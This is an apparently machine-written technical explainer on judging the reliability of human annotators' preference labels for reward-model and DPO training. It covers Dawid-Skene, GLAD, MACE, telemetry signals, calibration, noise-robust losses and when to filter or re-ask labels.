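An annotator who thinks "helpful" means comforting can pass every repeat test without trying to cheat. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answer correctly warns against it in one blunt sentence, and the other is kind but never addresses the question. The annotator reads both carefully and chooses the kind one, then chooses it again a week later and again when the answers have switched sides.

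The formula for repeats includes the chance that an annotator is paying attention and the chance that they change their mind, but not whether they are answering the intended question. An annotator with a firm misunderstanding therefore scores higher than one who understands the instructions but finds the comparison close. Rewording the repeated question may reveal the misunderstanding if the new version is more explicit, but replacing "helpful" with "useful" probably won't.

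Gold questions can catch a misreading only if it leads to a wrong answer. With many near-certain questions it doesn't, because the better answer is better by every standard. If the developer pairs a correct, friendly answer with a rude and useless one, the annotator who values comfort still passes. The medicine question would expose the problem, because one answer is more comforting and the other is more informative. But such a question is fair only if the developer has told annotators which standard to use.

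Ghafouri and colleagues recommend two other methods for finding misreadings. One is to test whether groups of annotators who otherwise answer alike respond differently to particular items, which may mean they understand a word differently. The other is to interview 10 to 20 annotators about how they interpret the criteria and reach their judgments. An interview can reveal a mistake even if every annotator makes it, because the interviewer knows what the instructions were supposed to mean.

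## Combining signals into one estimate of reliability

No single check catches every kind of bad label. An annotator who consistently misreads the criterion passes every repeat test, and a careful professional reader can fail a time limit. A developer can combine evidence from several checks into one probability that a label is right. The oldest methods use only the labels, and they don't require known answers as long as several annotators label the same items.

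### Estimating accuracy from labels alone

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where doctors can give different answers and nobody knows the true one. They describe each annotator by a confusion matrix, which gives the chance of each possible label for each possible truth. This is an invented one for an annotator who leans towards the answer on the left:

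| Truth | Chance of choosing left | Chance of choosing right |
|---|---|---|
| Left answer is better | 95% | 5% |
| Right answer is better | 30% | 70% |

When this annotator chooses the right-hand answer, the odds that it is better rise 14-fold (70/5), but when they choose the left-hand answer, the odds that it is better rise only about threefold (95/30). A single accuracy figure would not show this difference.

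If the developer knew the confusion matrices, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each possible truth k for an item:

$$q(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(k, y_j)$$

Here π_k is the share of items whose true answer is k, y_j is annotator j's label, and θ_j(k, y_j) is the entry in that annotator's matrix. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example where two annotators choose category 1 and a third, more accurate annotator chooses category 2. Category 1 has only an 11% chance of being right, partly because it is rare in the example. If both categories were equally common, its chance would be 34%.

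The developer doesn't know the matrices, and estimating them seems to require the true answers. Dawid and Skene get around this by alternating between the two:

1. Guess the true answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each annotator's confusion matrix as if the guesses were true. If an item has a 70% chance of being a "left" item, it counts as 0.7 of one.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.
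4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This procedure is called expectation-maximization, or EM. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each judge the same 100 comparisons. To simplify the arithmetic, we replace each annotator's matrix with one number, their accuracy, and assume left and right are equally likely to be better.

| Who disagrees with the other two | Comparisons | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance the majority is right, final |
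|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 44 | 99% | 98% |
| Ana | 12 | 66% | 40% |
| Ben | 14 | 74% | 77% |
| Cleo | 30 | 95% | 96% |

Ana sides with the majority 88% of the time, Ben 86% and Cleo 70%. The third column applies Bayes' rule with these rates as the starting accuracies. Recalculating the accuracies from that column gives 86%, 84% and 63%. After many more rounds they converge to 90%, 80% and 60%, and Ana's vote then outweighs Ben's and Cleo's combined. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", though it can converge to a poor solution if the starting guesses are bad.

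It usually makes fewer errors than a simple majority vote. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) reports results on three sets of labels from Mechanical Turk workers. Compared with majority voting, the error rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0% on a text-retrieval task, from 21.3% to 12.0% on bird images, and from 10.3% to 7.3% on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

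### Why the method needs three annotators

In the simplified version, three agreement rates are enough to work out everyone's accuracy. Ana and Ben agree on 74 comparisons, Ana and Cleo on 58, and Ben and Cleo on 56. If c is twice the agreement rate minus 1, then

$$2p_{\text{Ana}} - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{Ana,Ben}}\; c_{\text{Ana,Cleo}}}{c_{\text{Ben,Cleo}}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.16}{0.12}} = 0.8$$

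so Ana is right 90% of the time. Without Cleo, the developer would know only that Ana and Ben agree 74% of the time. They could be right 90% and 80% of the time, or 85% each, or one could be perfect and the other right 74% of the time.

Even with three annotators, the same labels fit two different sets of accuracies. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60% would produce the same labels as accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% with every true answer reversed. Ibrahim and colleagues note that developers choose between the two by assuming that annotators are usually right.

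Known answers can partly make up for having too few annotators. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to labels from only two annotators, both AI classifiers, and used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates. With two annotators, many solutions fit the data equally well, so the result probably depends heavily on those 400 labels.

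Preference datasets often have the more basic problem of too little overlap. If each comparison gets one label, there is no agreement to measure.

### Adding difficulty and guessing

The Dawid-Skene model treats every item as equally hard. GLAD, which Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, gives each annotator an ability α and each item an easiness β:

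$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

An annotator with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with easiness 1, and 55% of the time on an item with easiness 0.1. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model with a personal factor for each annotator, except that easiness replaces the size of the reward difference.

Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 people labelling 1,000 images, half of them hard. GLAD got 4.5% of the images wrong, the Dawid-Skene method 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. Bad labellers must have outnumbered good ones 25 to 1, although the paper states the reverse. Good labellers were right on 95% of the hard images, so a vote among 48 of them would almost never fail, whereas 48 bad labellers and two good ones would give an error close to 11%. GLAD therefore showed its advantage in a crowd where nearly everyone was close to guessing on the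 hard images. When real people had to tell smiles of enjoyment from social smiles, GLAD agreed with experts on 78% of the images, compared with 72% for majority voting.

Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, model guessing instead of difficulty. On each item, annotator j either tries, with probability θ_j, and gives the right answer, or guesses from a fixed set of habits ξ_j, such as "usually the option on the left":

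$$P(\text{label } l \mid \text{truth } t) = \theta_j\,[l = t] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(l)$$

The bracket is 1 if the label matches the truth and 0 otherwise. MACE assumes that people are always right when they try. This is false, but Hovy and colleagues accept it because a model with more parameters can fit coincidences in the data. MACE matched or beat majority voting on all three of their datasets, with gains of up to 3 percentage points. When they kept only the 90% of items with the most certain answers, accuracy on judging the order of events rose from 94% to 97%.

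MACE is attractive for comparing chatbot answers because θ_j estimates attention, which response times and scrolling records also measure.

### What agreement can and cannot identify

Many projects skip these models and report only inter-annotator agreement, often as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

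Kappa depends on how common each label is. Suppose two annotators mark answers as harmful or harmless, each is right 90% of the time, and they agree on 82% of the answers. If half of the answers are harmful, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are harmful, chance agreement is 76% and kappa falls to 0.25, although the annotators are just as accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter use the same example but get −0.053, because they treat 90% accuracy as 90% agreement. Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid this problem if the interface shuffles the answers, since the labels "left" and "right" are then about equally common.

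Hovy and colleagues checked how well several measures tracked annotators' true accuracy. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Does one sentence follow from another? | Order of events | Word senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with others | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Average kappa | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| MACE, basic version | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| MACE, assuming most people either try or don't | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

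Plain agreement between annotators measures reliability fairly well, so a developer can use it to decide whose work to review first. Using it to decide whom to remove is riskier because, as Hovy and colleagues point out, removing the annotator who agrees least always raises average agreement, even if that person's labels were good. A developer could keep doing this until only one annotator, in perfect agreement, was left.

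The final labels can be good even when agreement is low. Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 labels for each use of an ambiguous word. The Dawid-Skene method assigned a label with high certainty to most of these uses, even for words on which trained annotators had often disagreed. But that certainty is the method's own estimate, which tends to be too high.

The most serious weakness of agreement, and of every model built on it, is that annotators can make the same mistakes. Suppose that Ana and Ben always choose the longer answer, which is better 60% of the time, while Cleo reads carefully and is right 90% of the time. Ana and Ben always agree with each other, and Cleo agrees with each of them 58% of the time. The formula for three annotators then gives an accuracy of 100% for Ana and Ben and 58% for Cleo.

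The formula fails because it assumes that, for any given true answer, annotators' errors are unrelated to each other. Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that first group annotators whose answers are correlated, then treat each group as having one shared opinion. These methods beat the ordinary ones in simulations with 80 annotators in four groups. In the small example, they would correctly merge Ana and Ben, but that would leave only two independent opinions, too few to show which is better.

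Differences in taste cause a similar problem. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer short answers and 30% prefer detailed ones. GLAD would give the minority a negative ability, as it does for people who understand the task but reverse their labels. It would then count each of their votes for a detailed answer as a vote for the short one. Whitehill and colleagues present this flipping as protection against saboteurs and people who misread the instructions. It works for a question about smiles, but on a question of taste it reverses honest votes.

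### Adding time, confidence and self-consistency

The recorded signals provide evidence that doesn't depend on other annotators. The simplest way to include them is Bayes' rule in odds form. The developer starts with the odds that the annotator was attentive. For each signal, the developer then multiplies the odds by the signal's frequency among attentive labels divided by its frequency among inattentive ones.

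Suppose that annotators are paying attention when they give 90% of labels, so the odds that they paid attention to any given label are 9 to 1. An annotator gives one label very quickly and reports high confidence in it.

| Evidence | Share of attentive labels | Share of inattentive labels | Odds of attention | Probability of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 9 | 0.90 |
| Very fast answer | 5% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.43 |
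| High stated confidence | 50% | 70% | 0.54 | 0.35 |

High confidence lowers the probability here because the example assumes that people who aren't paying attention often click the top of the scale.

The probability that the label is right depends on both the probability of attention and how accurate attentive and inattentive labels are. If attentive labels are right 85% of the time and inattentive ones 50%, this label has a 0.35 × 85% + 0.65 × 50% = 62% chance of being right, down from 82% before the developer looked at the signals.

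Self-consistency mainly affects the starting odds. If repeated items suggest that an annotator is attentive only 60% of the time, the odds start at 1.5 to 1, and the same two signals reduce the probability of attention to 8%. For an annotator who is attentive 98% of the time, the signals reduce that probability only to 74%. Repeating the item in question is more informative. Suppose attentive people change their minds 10% of the time. If the annotator with 9-to-1 odds later gives the opposite answer to the same item, the probability that the original label was attentive falls from 35% to 13%.

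Researchers have built the signals directly into the label-only models. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues jointly estimate each worker's confusion matrix, how often the worker makes a genuine attempt, how long each task should take, and the true labels. They assume that spammers and lazy workers are either much faster or much slower than others. On two datasets, they found that the final labels were up to 11% more accurate than those from existing methods. But the task was linking names in a text to the right entity, where a genuine attempt takes a more predictable amount of time than comparing two long chatbot answers.

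Oyama, Baba and colleagues (2013), in *EM-Based Inference of True Labels Using Confidence Judgments*, extended the Dawid-Skene model to include confidence ratings, and found that the ratings can improve accuracy. Their model allows for differences in how well workers judge their own answers, which affect how much a rating should count. In the earlier example of three annotators who were each right 80% of the time, a high rating from annotator A multiplies the odds that the label is right by 2.25, from 4 to 9. Annotator C gave every label the same high rating, so C's ratings don't change the odds.

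### Signals that overlap

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the signals are independent once we know whether the annotator was attentive, which is often false. Suppose the log also shows that half of answer B never appeared on screen, which is true of 5% of attentive labels and 60% of inattentive ones. Counting this as new evidence would cut the odds of attention by a further factor of 12, and the probability would drop from 43% after the fast answer alone to 6%.

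But someone who answers very fast hardly has time to scroll. Suppose that among very fast labels, half of B stays hidden for 50% of attentive annotators (perhaps because A was obviously better) and 75% of inattentive ones. The correct ratio is then 50/75, and the probability of attention falls only to 33%. The general rule is

$$P(s_1, s_2 \mid \text{attentive}) = P(s_1 \mid \text{attentive}) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1, \text{attentive})$$

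with the same rule for inattentive labels. The last term is the one that the shortcut gets wrong.

The overlap can even reverse a signal's effect on the estimate. Attentive people tend to be both fast and confident when the choice is easy. If 80% of attentive annotators and 70% of inattentive ones report high confidence when they answer very fast, the high rating in the Bayes example should raise the probability of attention from 43% to 46% instead of lowering it to 35%.

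### Training a classifier on known outcomes

With ten signals, a developer can't work out every overlap by hand. The alternative is to train a classifier on labels that the developer knows to be right or wrong, for instance from gold questions. A basic choice is logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + b_3 x_1 x_2$$

Here x₁ might be 1 for a very fast answer and x₂ might be 1 for high confidence. The software fits all the weights together, so two signals that carry the same information share the weight instead of being counted twice. The last term adjusts the estimate for answers that are both fast and confident, beyond the separate effects of speed and confidence.

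A classifier can look much better than it is if the developer tests it on the same people who provided the training data. Suppose one annotator always takes about 40 seconds, uses a small screen and is usually wrong. The classifier can learn to recognize that person, score well on their other labels and be useless for anyone new. The developer should put all of an annotator's labels in either the training set or the test set.

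Holding out whole tasks matters for the same reason. Thirty seconds is fast for comparing two long essays but slow for comparing two one-line answers, so a classifier trained on essays may flag the wrong labels when the project moves to short answers. If the developer plans to use the classifier on both new people and new tasks, the test should use annotators and tasks that are both absent from the training data.

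Developers should also compare the score with simple baselines. Goyal and colleagues' behavioural model, for example, did only slightly better on new workers than assuming every label was correct. A developer who already has an annotator's past accuracy should check whether telemetry improves on it.

### Are the combined probabilities calibrated?

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) tested the calibration of several methods for combining labels on 39 human-annotated datasets. Vote shares were generally underconfident, while the Dawid-Skene method, GLAD and CrowdFM (a neural network pretrained on synthetic labels) were overconfident.

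Vote shares understate the chance that the winning answer is right. If five annotators are each right 70% of the time and vote 4 to 1, the vote share is 80%, but the winning answer has a 93% chance of being right. The gap grows with larger crowds, and with 1,000 such annotators the vote share stays near 70% while the majority is practically always right. Singer and colleagues prove that, in very large crowds, vote shares can be calibrated only if the annotators are almost always right.

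They also prove that the full Bayesian calculation is perfectly calibrated when its model of the annotators is correct, so the overconfidence must come from wrong assumptions or badly estimated accuracies. Shared mistakes are a likely cause, because a method that assumes independence counts five people who fell for the same persuasive sentence as five separate pieces of evidence.

Temperature scaling is a simpler version of the log-odds correction for confidence ratings. It divides the log-odds by a number T, so if T is 2, a probability of 99% becomes 91%. T is the only number to fit, but fitting it requires items with known answers. Singer and colleagues also tried averaging each method's probabilities with those from majority voting and the Dawid-Skene method before scaling, in the hope that underconfidence and overconfidence would cancel out. The table gives the average calibration error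 in percentage points.

| Method | Original | After temperature scaling | After averaging and scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Dawid-Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| GLAD | 13.7 | 6.1 | 6.3 |
| CrowdFM | 12.5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

Scaling more than halves the error of the three complex methods but barely reduces the error of majority voting. This may be partly because a vote share doesn't reflect the number of voters. A 3-to-2 vote and a 60-to-40 vote both give 60%, although the larger vote is much stronger evidence, so no single value of T can correct both.

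Results on individual datasets differ from these averages. In the dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the Dawid-Skene method had an error of 6.8 points and majority voting had an error of 16.9. A developer therefore has to measure overconfidence on their own task instead of assuming a standard amount.

### When good-looking behaviour goes with bad outcomes

*Knowing What You Know* (Sinha and Pandey, 2026) gives the clearest warning about using telemetry without known outcomes. It analysed 541,621 reviews by 483 bookkeepers over six months in an accounting system. An AI model had categorised each transaction, and a bookkeeper either confirmed the category (71% of the time) or corrected it. The study counted a correction as right if it "survived", meaning that no other reviewer later overturned it.

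They then scored each bookkeeper's work for each client from behaviour alone. The profile rewarded quick decisions, long runs of the same decision and few changes to one's own earlier work:

$$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{time score} + 0.3 \times (1 - \text{self-correction rate}) + 0.3 \times \text{consistency}$$

These signs of competence ranked the reviewers in the wrong order, although a manager might well choose them. Corrections survived 68.8% of the time for high scorers and 98.7% of the time for low scorers.

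Sinha and Pandey's explanation is that experts and overconfident people behave alike. Both decide quickly and seldom go back, the experts because they are right and the others because they don't stop to think. However, the time score peaked at 30 to 300 seconds and dropped by half below 10 seconds, so it didn't reward the very fastest work. The consistency score suggests a further explanation. It gave full marks to anyone whose runs of the same decision averaged five or more. If 71% of the AI's answers deserve confirmation and the errors are scattered at random, a perfect reviewer's runs would average only about 2.4 decisions. The score therefore favoured people who kept making the same decision over people who varied their decisions to fit each transaction.

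The paper also reports that, among reviewers who rarely changed their own work, corrections by the "experts" survived 99.2% of the time and those by the "overconfident" group only 5.2%. These figures are weak evidence because Sinha and Pandey sorted reviewers into the two groups by whether their corrections survived at least 85% of the time, which made a large gap inevitable. The useful finding is that the overconfident group had the higher behaviour score, at 76.2 against 70.1.

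The 5.2% figure is also hard to reconcile with another result. When reviewers were grouped by length of service, 98.5% to 99.4% of corrections survived in every group. With so few failures overall, the overconfident group can have made at most about 2% of all corrections, although it accounts for 16% of the bookkeeper-client pairs in the analysis. Many of those pairs probably made very few corrections, and a survival rate based on one or two corrections depends mostly on chance. The same problem could affect the 68.8% figure for high scorers.

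Survival is an imperfect measure of whether a correction is right. A wrong correction survives if nobody looks at it again, which may often happen when one bookkeeper handles a client's accounts for months, and a mistaken colleague can reverse a right one. Sinha and Pandey acknowledge that survival depends on the other reviewers' judgment. They also work for Docyt, the company whose system they studied, and nobody outside it has repeated the analysis.

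Even with these doubts, the study shows that a plausible score can easily point in the wrong direction, and nothing in the behaviour logs would have revealed the problem. When Sinha and Pandey counted the behaviour score only for reviewers whose corrections survived, its correlation with catching errors on hard cases was 0.07, so behaviour added very little once they knew the outcomes.

They had more success with a classifier trained on outcomes and tested on clients absent from the training data. It predicted whether a reviewer would confirm the AI's answer with an area under the curve of 0.845, compared with 0.662 for the AI's own confidence. But it relied mainly on the transaction and past confirmation rates rather than the reviewer's behavior, so it can help decide which items need human review but can't help judge how reliable each reviewer is.

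Developers can draw some conclusions from telemetry alone. If half of an answer never appeared on screen, the annotator didn't read that half, whatever label they gave. But to use telemetry to rank annotators or weight their labels, the developer also needs outcome data to learn whether fast or steady work goes with better labels on this particular task.

A small amount of outcome data can be enough to predict a worker's accuracy. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2017) studied workers who wrote questions and answers about images. A worker's accuracy on the first five tasks, about 70 question-answer pairs, predicted their accuracy at the end of their work with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when every worker was assumed to be average. The test included only people who stayed for at least 200 tasks, and those who leave early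 may be less predictable. In a related checking task, workers became about 25% faster with practice while their accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at response times could easily have mistaken experience for carelessness.

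## Dropping, down-weighting or re-asking doubtful labels

Suppose the signals give a developer an estimate, e, of the chance that a label is wrong. The developer can discard the label, reduce its influence on training, or pay someone to judge the item again. The best choice depends on why the label is doubtful, because a probable misclick and a difference of opinion can have the same e.

### Changing the loss

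Suppose an annotator chose A and the reward model currently gives A a lead of d points over B. The ordinary loss is −log σ(d). The developer can multiply it by a weight w between 0 and 1:

$$\text{weighted loss} = -w\,\log\sigma(d)$$

A weight of 0 discards the label. One natural choice is w = 1 − 2e, where e is the probability that the label is wrong, so the weight is 0 when the label is as likely to be wrong as right.

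A flip-corrected loss allows for the chance that the label is the reverse of what a careful annotator would have chosen. "A" can appear in the data because a careful annotator would pick A and the label is right, or because a careful annotator would pick B and the label is wrong:

$$\text{flip-corrected loss} = -\log\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(d) + e\,\sigma(-d)\big]$$

A soft target asks the model to give A a probability of 1 − e instead of 1. A debiased loss subtracts the effect that wrong labels have on average:

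$$\text{soft target} = -(1-e)\log\sigma(d) - e\log\sigma(-d), \qquad \text{debiased} = \frac{-(1-e)\log\sigma(d) + e\log\sigma(-d)}{1-2e}$$

The table gives the results for d = −2, when the label is A but the model scores B two points higher. The pull is how strongly the label moves the scores towards A.

| Loss | Value, e = 0.05 | Value, e = 0.30 | Pull, e = 0.05 | Pull, e = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
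| Ordinary | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Weighted, w = 1 − 2e | 1.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Soft target | 2.03 | 1.53 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Flip-corrected | 1.85 | 1.06 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Debiased | 2.24 | 3.63 | 0.94 | 1.63 |

The flip-corrected loss weakens this label the most because it uses the model's prediction as evidence. With e = 0.30, the label starts with a 70% chance of being right. The model gives B an 88% chance, so by Bayes' rule the label's chance of being right falls to 24%. This helps if the model is right about B, but if the model has wrongly learned to favour long answers, the loss will treat correct labels for short answers as probable mistakes, and training will mostly ignore the labels that could fix the bias. A fixed weight avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on d.

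*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) treats the soft target as an approximation to the flip-corrected loss, but the two lead to different models. With e = 0.30, the soft target stops increasing A's lead at 0.85 points, which corresponds to a 70% chance of choosing A. That is appropriate if 30% of people really prefer B, but the probability is too low if everyone prefers A and the 30% is the chance of a misclick.

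The debiased loss nearly doubles this label's influence on training. Over many labels, the extra influence of right and wrong ones cancels out, but a single wrong label can do more harm than before. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the formula fails at e = 0.5, where the labels are pure noise, and puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%.

### Tests with deliberately reversed labels

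Researchers have mostly tested these losses with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot on labels without a separate reward model. In DPO, the lead d depends on how much training has raised the probability of each answer.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, reversed up to 40% of the labels in two datasets, using features of the text to decide which ones. Their flip-corrected loss learned a separate e for each item from the lengths of the answers, while the soft-target and debiased losses used one e for the whole dataset. With 40% of labels reversed in one dataset, a small model agreed with 51.9% of clean test labels when trained with the ordinary loss, 53.9% with the soft target, 47.7% with the debiased loss and 70.8% with the flip-corrected loss. Because the errors were unusually predictable and the other losses didn't vary e by item,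 the result mainly shows the value of a good e for each item.

In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) reversed labels at random instead. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each label a reliability weight, which serves the same purpose as 1 − e in the flip-corrected loss. The weight is lower when the model strongly disagrees with the label. The table shows how often another reward model preferred each chatbot's answers to those of a chatbot trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels.

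| Method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Soft target | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Debiased | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO (a rival method) | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO may help mainly by keeping the model from fitting every label too closely, rather than by finding the wrong labels. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the others. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed labels no more often than chance, yet it performed as well as RW-DPO. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO on data with no reversed labels.

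Neither team estimated e from confidence ratings, response times or other records of annotators' behaviour, so it remains unclear how well these losses would work with such estimates.

### Margins for stronger preferences

Developers can also give labels different amounts of influence according to how strong the annotator said the preference was. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbot models, introduced a margin m for this purpose:

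$$-\log\sigma(d - m)$$

In the larger of two versions, the margin m was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". If the chosen answer already leads by two points, a label with no margin has a pull of 0.12. A "significantly better" label has a pull of 0.73, because the lead is still short of the three-point margin.

The margin made Meta's reward model more accurate on pairs that were easy to tell apart. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed it because the gains shrank as the dataset grew. No way of using preference strength has become standard, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

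*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared using human ratings of preference strength (1, 2 or 3) as margins and as weights in the loss. On RewardBench, the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, while the weighted loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the rating, scored 92.7. Weighting makes the model learn more from strong preferences without requiring the preferred response's score to lead by a particular amount. Each method has only one reported score, so a difference this small could be due to chance.

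More recent results are mixed. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained chatbots on human strength ratings and used a reward model to compare their answers with those from ordinary DPO. With margins alone, a 1-billion-parameter model won 50.6% of 800 comparisons, which is no clear gain, and an 8-billion-parameter model won 54.8%. The larger model won 65.3% when they also adjusted for answer length and for a learned measure of each prompt's uncertainty. They trained each version only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

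Margins may improve a chatbot's answers more than its ability to predict labels. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) set margins using scores from AI models. Accuracy rose only from 71.2% to 71.9%, but a reward model scored the new chatbot's answers higher 61.3% of the time. They also tried asking which of two preferences is stronger, so that annotators don't have to rate either one with a number. This worked even better with GPT-4.1 as the annotator, but they didn't test it with people. Kaufmann and colleagues used human strength ratings to rank comparisons, and the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

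### Keeping disagreement in the target

If 70% of careful annotators prefer A, a majority vote labels the item "A", as if everyone had agreed. In an artificial example from *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's probabilities to match the majority votes. The calibration error measured against the votes fell from 3.3% to 1.1%, but measured against the annotators' actual answers it rose from 6.3% to 9.6%. A developer who checked only against the votes would think the model had improved.

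The same problem appeared with real annotators. On a set of sentence pairs with 100 labels each, temperature scaling left an error of 10.6% when fitted to the majority votes and 3.2% when fitted to the full distribution of answers. Across four datasets, the best method that used the full distribution reduced the error by 55% to 87% compared with voting. Two of those datasets were medical images labeled by simulated annotators, and none contained chatbot comparisons.

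One randomly chosen label per item worked about as well as the full distribution, with an error of 2.8% on the sentence pairs. A single label is a poor guide to its item, but the developer is fitting only one number across many items, so the randomness averages out. A developer who can afford five labels per item should therefore keep all five instead of only the most common one.

The full distribution still includes careless mistakes. If careful annotators split 75 to 25 and 10% of labels are reversed by accident, the recorded labels split 70 to 30, because 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%. The flip-corrected loss reverses this calculation, so the developer can use it to correct for the accidents and keep the disagreement. This works only if e is the chance of an accidental reversal and doesn't also count people who honestly prefer B.

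### When a second label is worth its cost

A second label on a doubtful item costs as much as a first label on a new one, so the developer should compare the value of the two. Suppose a right label is worth 1, a wrong label −1 and a discarded label 0. Suppose also that the doubtful label has a 30% chance of being wrong and that other annotators are right 80% of the time. Using the doubtful label is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

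| | Wrong label costs 1 | Wrong label costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the doubtful label | 0.40 | 0 (discard it) |
| Value after a second label | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Gain from re-asking | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Gain from labelling a new item | 0.60 | 0 (too unreliable to use) |

When mistakes do little harm, as may be true in a large training set, labeling a new item is worth three times as much as re-asking. When mistakes do serious harm, a label is reliable enough to use only if a second label matches it. The two match 62% of the time, and matching labels are right 90% of the time. Re-asking therefore makes more sense for test sets, gold questions and safety judgments. If a unit is worth $2 and a label costs 50 cents, re-asking when mistakes do serious harm gains 52 cents, slightly more than the label costs.

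An expert who is right 95% of the time would raise the gain in the expensive case from 0.26 to 0.70, so it would be worth paying the expert up to 2.7 times as much as the second annotator. This applies only to questions with a right answer, because on a matter of taste the expert just adds another opinion.

For the same reason, the most doubtful item isn't always the best one to re-ask. Suppose one label has a 40% chance of being wrong because the annotator rushed, but careful people would agree on the answer 90% of the time. Another has a 50% chance of being "wrong" because careful people are evenly split. One more careful label cuts the first item's error from 40% to 10% and leaves the second at 50%. The developer can measure the benefit of asking as

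$$\text{information gained} = H(\text{next answer}) - H(\text{next answer, if the true split were known})$$

where H is uncertainty in bits. The rushed item gives 0.98 − 0.47 = 0.51 bits, and the evenly split one gives 1 − 1 = 0. A developer who always chose the item with the highest e would spend money on the wrong one.

It usually takes more than one label to tell the two kinds of item apart. Luo and colleagues prove that when half of all labels are reversed, even a developer who knew the true reward difference would misjudge whether a label was reversed in 12% of cases if that difference is two points, and in 38% if it is half a point. Checking whether people repeat their own answers helps, since those who firmly disagree with each other do.

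Developers should also avoid re-asking only the labels that contradict the reward model. Wrong labels that match the model's predictions would then stay in the data, and the labels overall would shift towards those predictions. Re-asking a random sample as well shows how common such errors are.

### What filtering removes

Filtering tends to remove the hardest items first. Wang and colleagues dropped about 10% of their comparisons because the ratings were too far apart, and another 22% because the average was close to a tie. They wanted to avoid training on preferences they couldn't estimate confidently. But the remaining comparisons include few close calls, so a reward model trained only on them may learn that one answer is nearly always clearly better.

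Filtering by agreement can also discard good labels that reflect unusual opinions. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested this on two datasets in which earlier quality checks had identified the spammers, who made up 15% and 19% of annotators. They ranked annotators with MACE (the model of guessing described earlier), average kappa, and CrowdTruth (which scores people mainly by how well they agree with others), then removed the lowest scorers.

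The filters identified spammers best when they removed only 2% to 4% of annotators. On one dataset, a survey of crowdworkers' opinions, no filter did better than treating everyone as honest. Removing more than about 5% of annotators moved the average answers away from those of the real non-spammers. Many spammers gave answers that looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always gives the most popular answer often agrees with others, so a filter based on agreement may keep them and remove an honest dissenter.

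Filtering can change a study's conclusions. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) found that CrowdTruth filtering changed which results about political and gender groups were statistically significant. Ghafouri and colleagues' simulations of harm ratings provide weaker evidence for the same concern.

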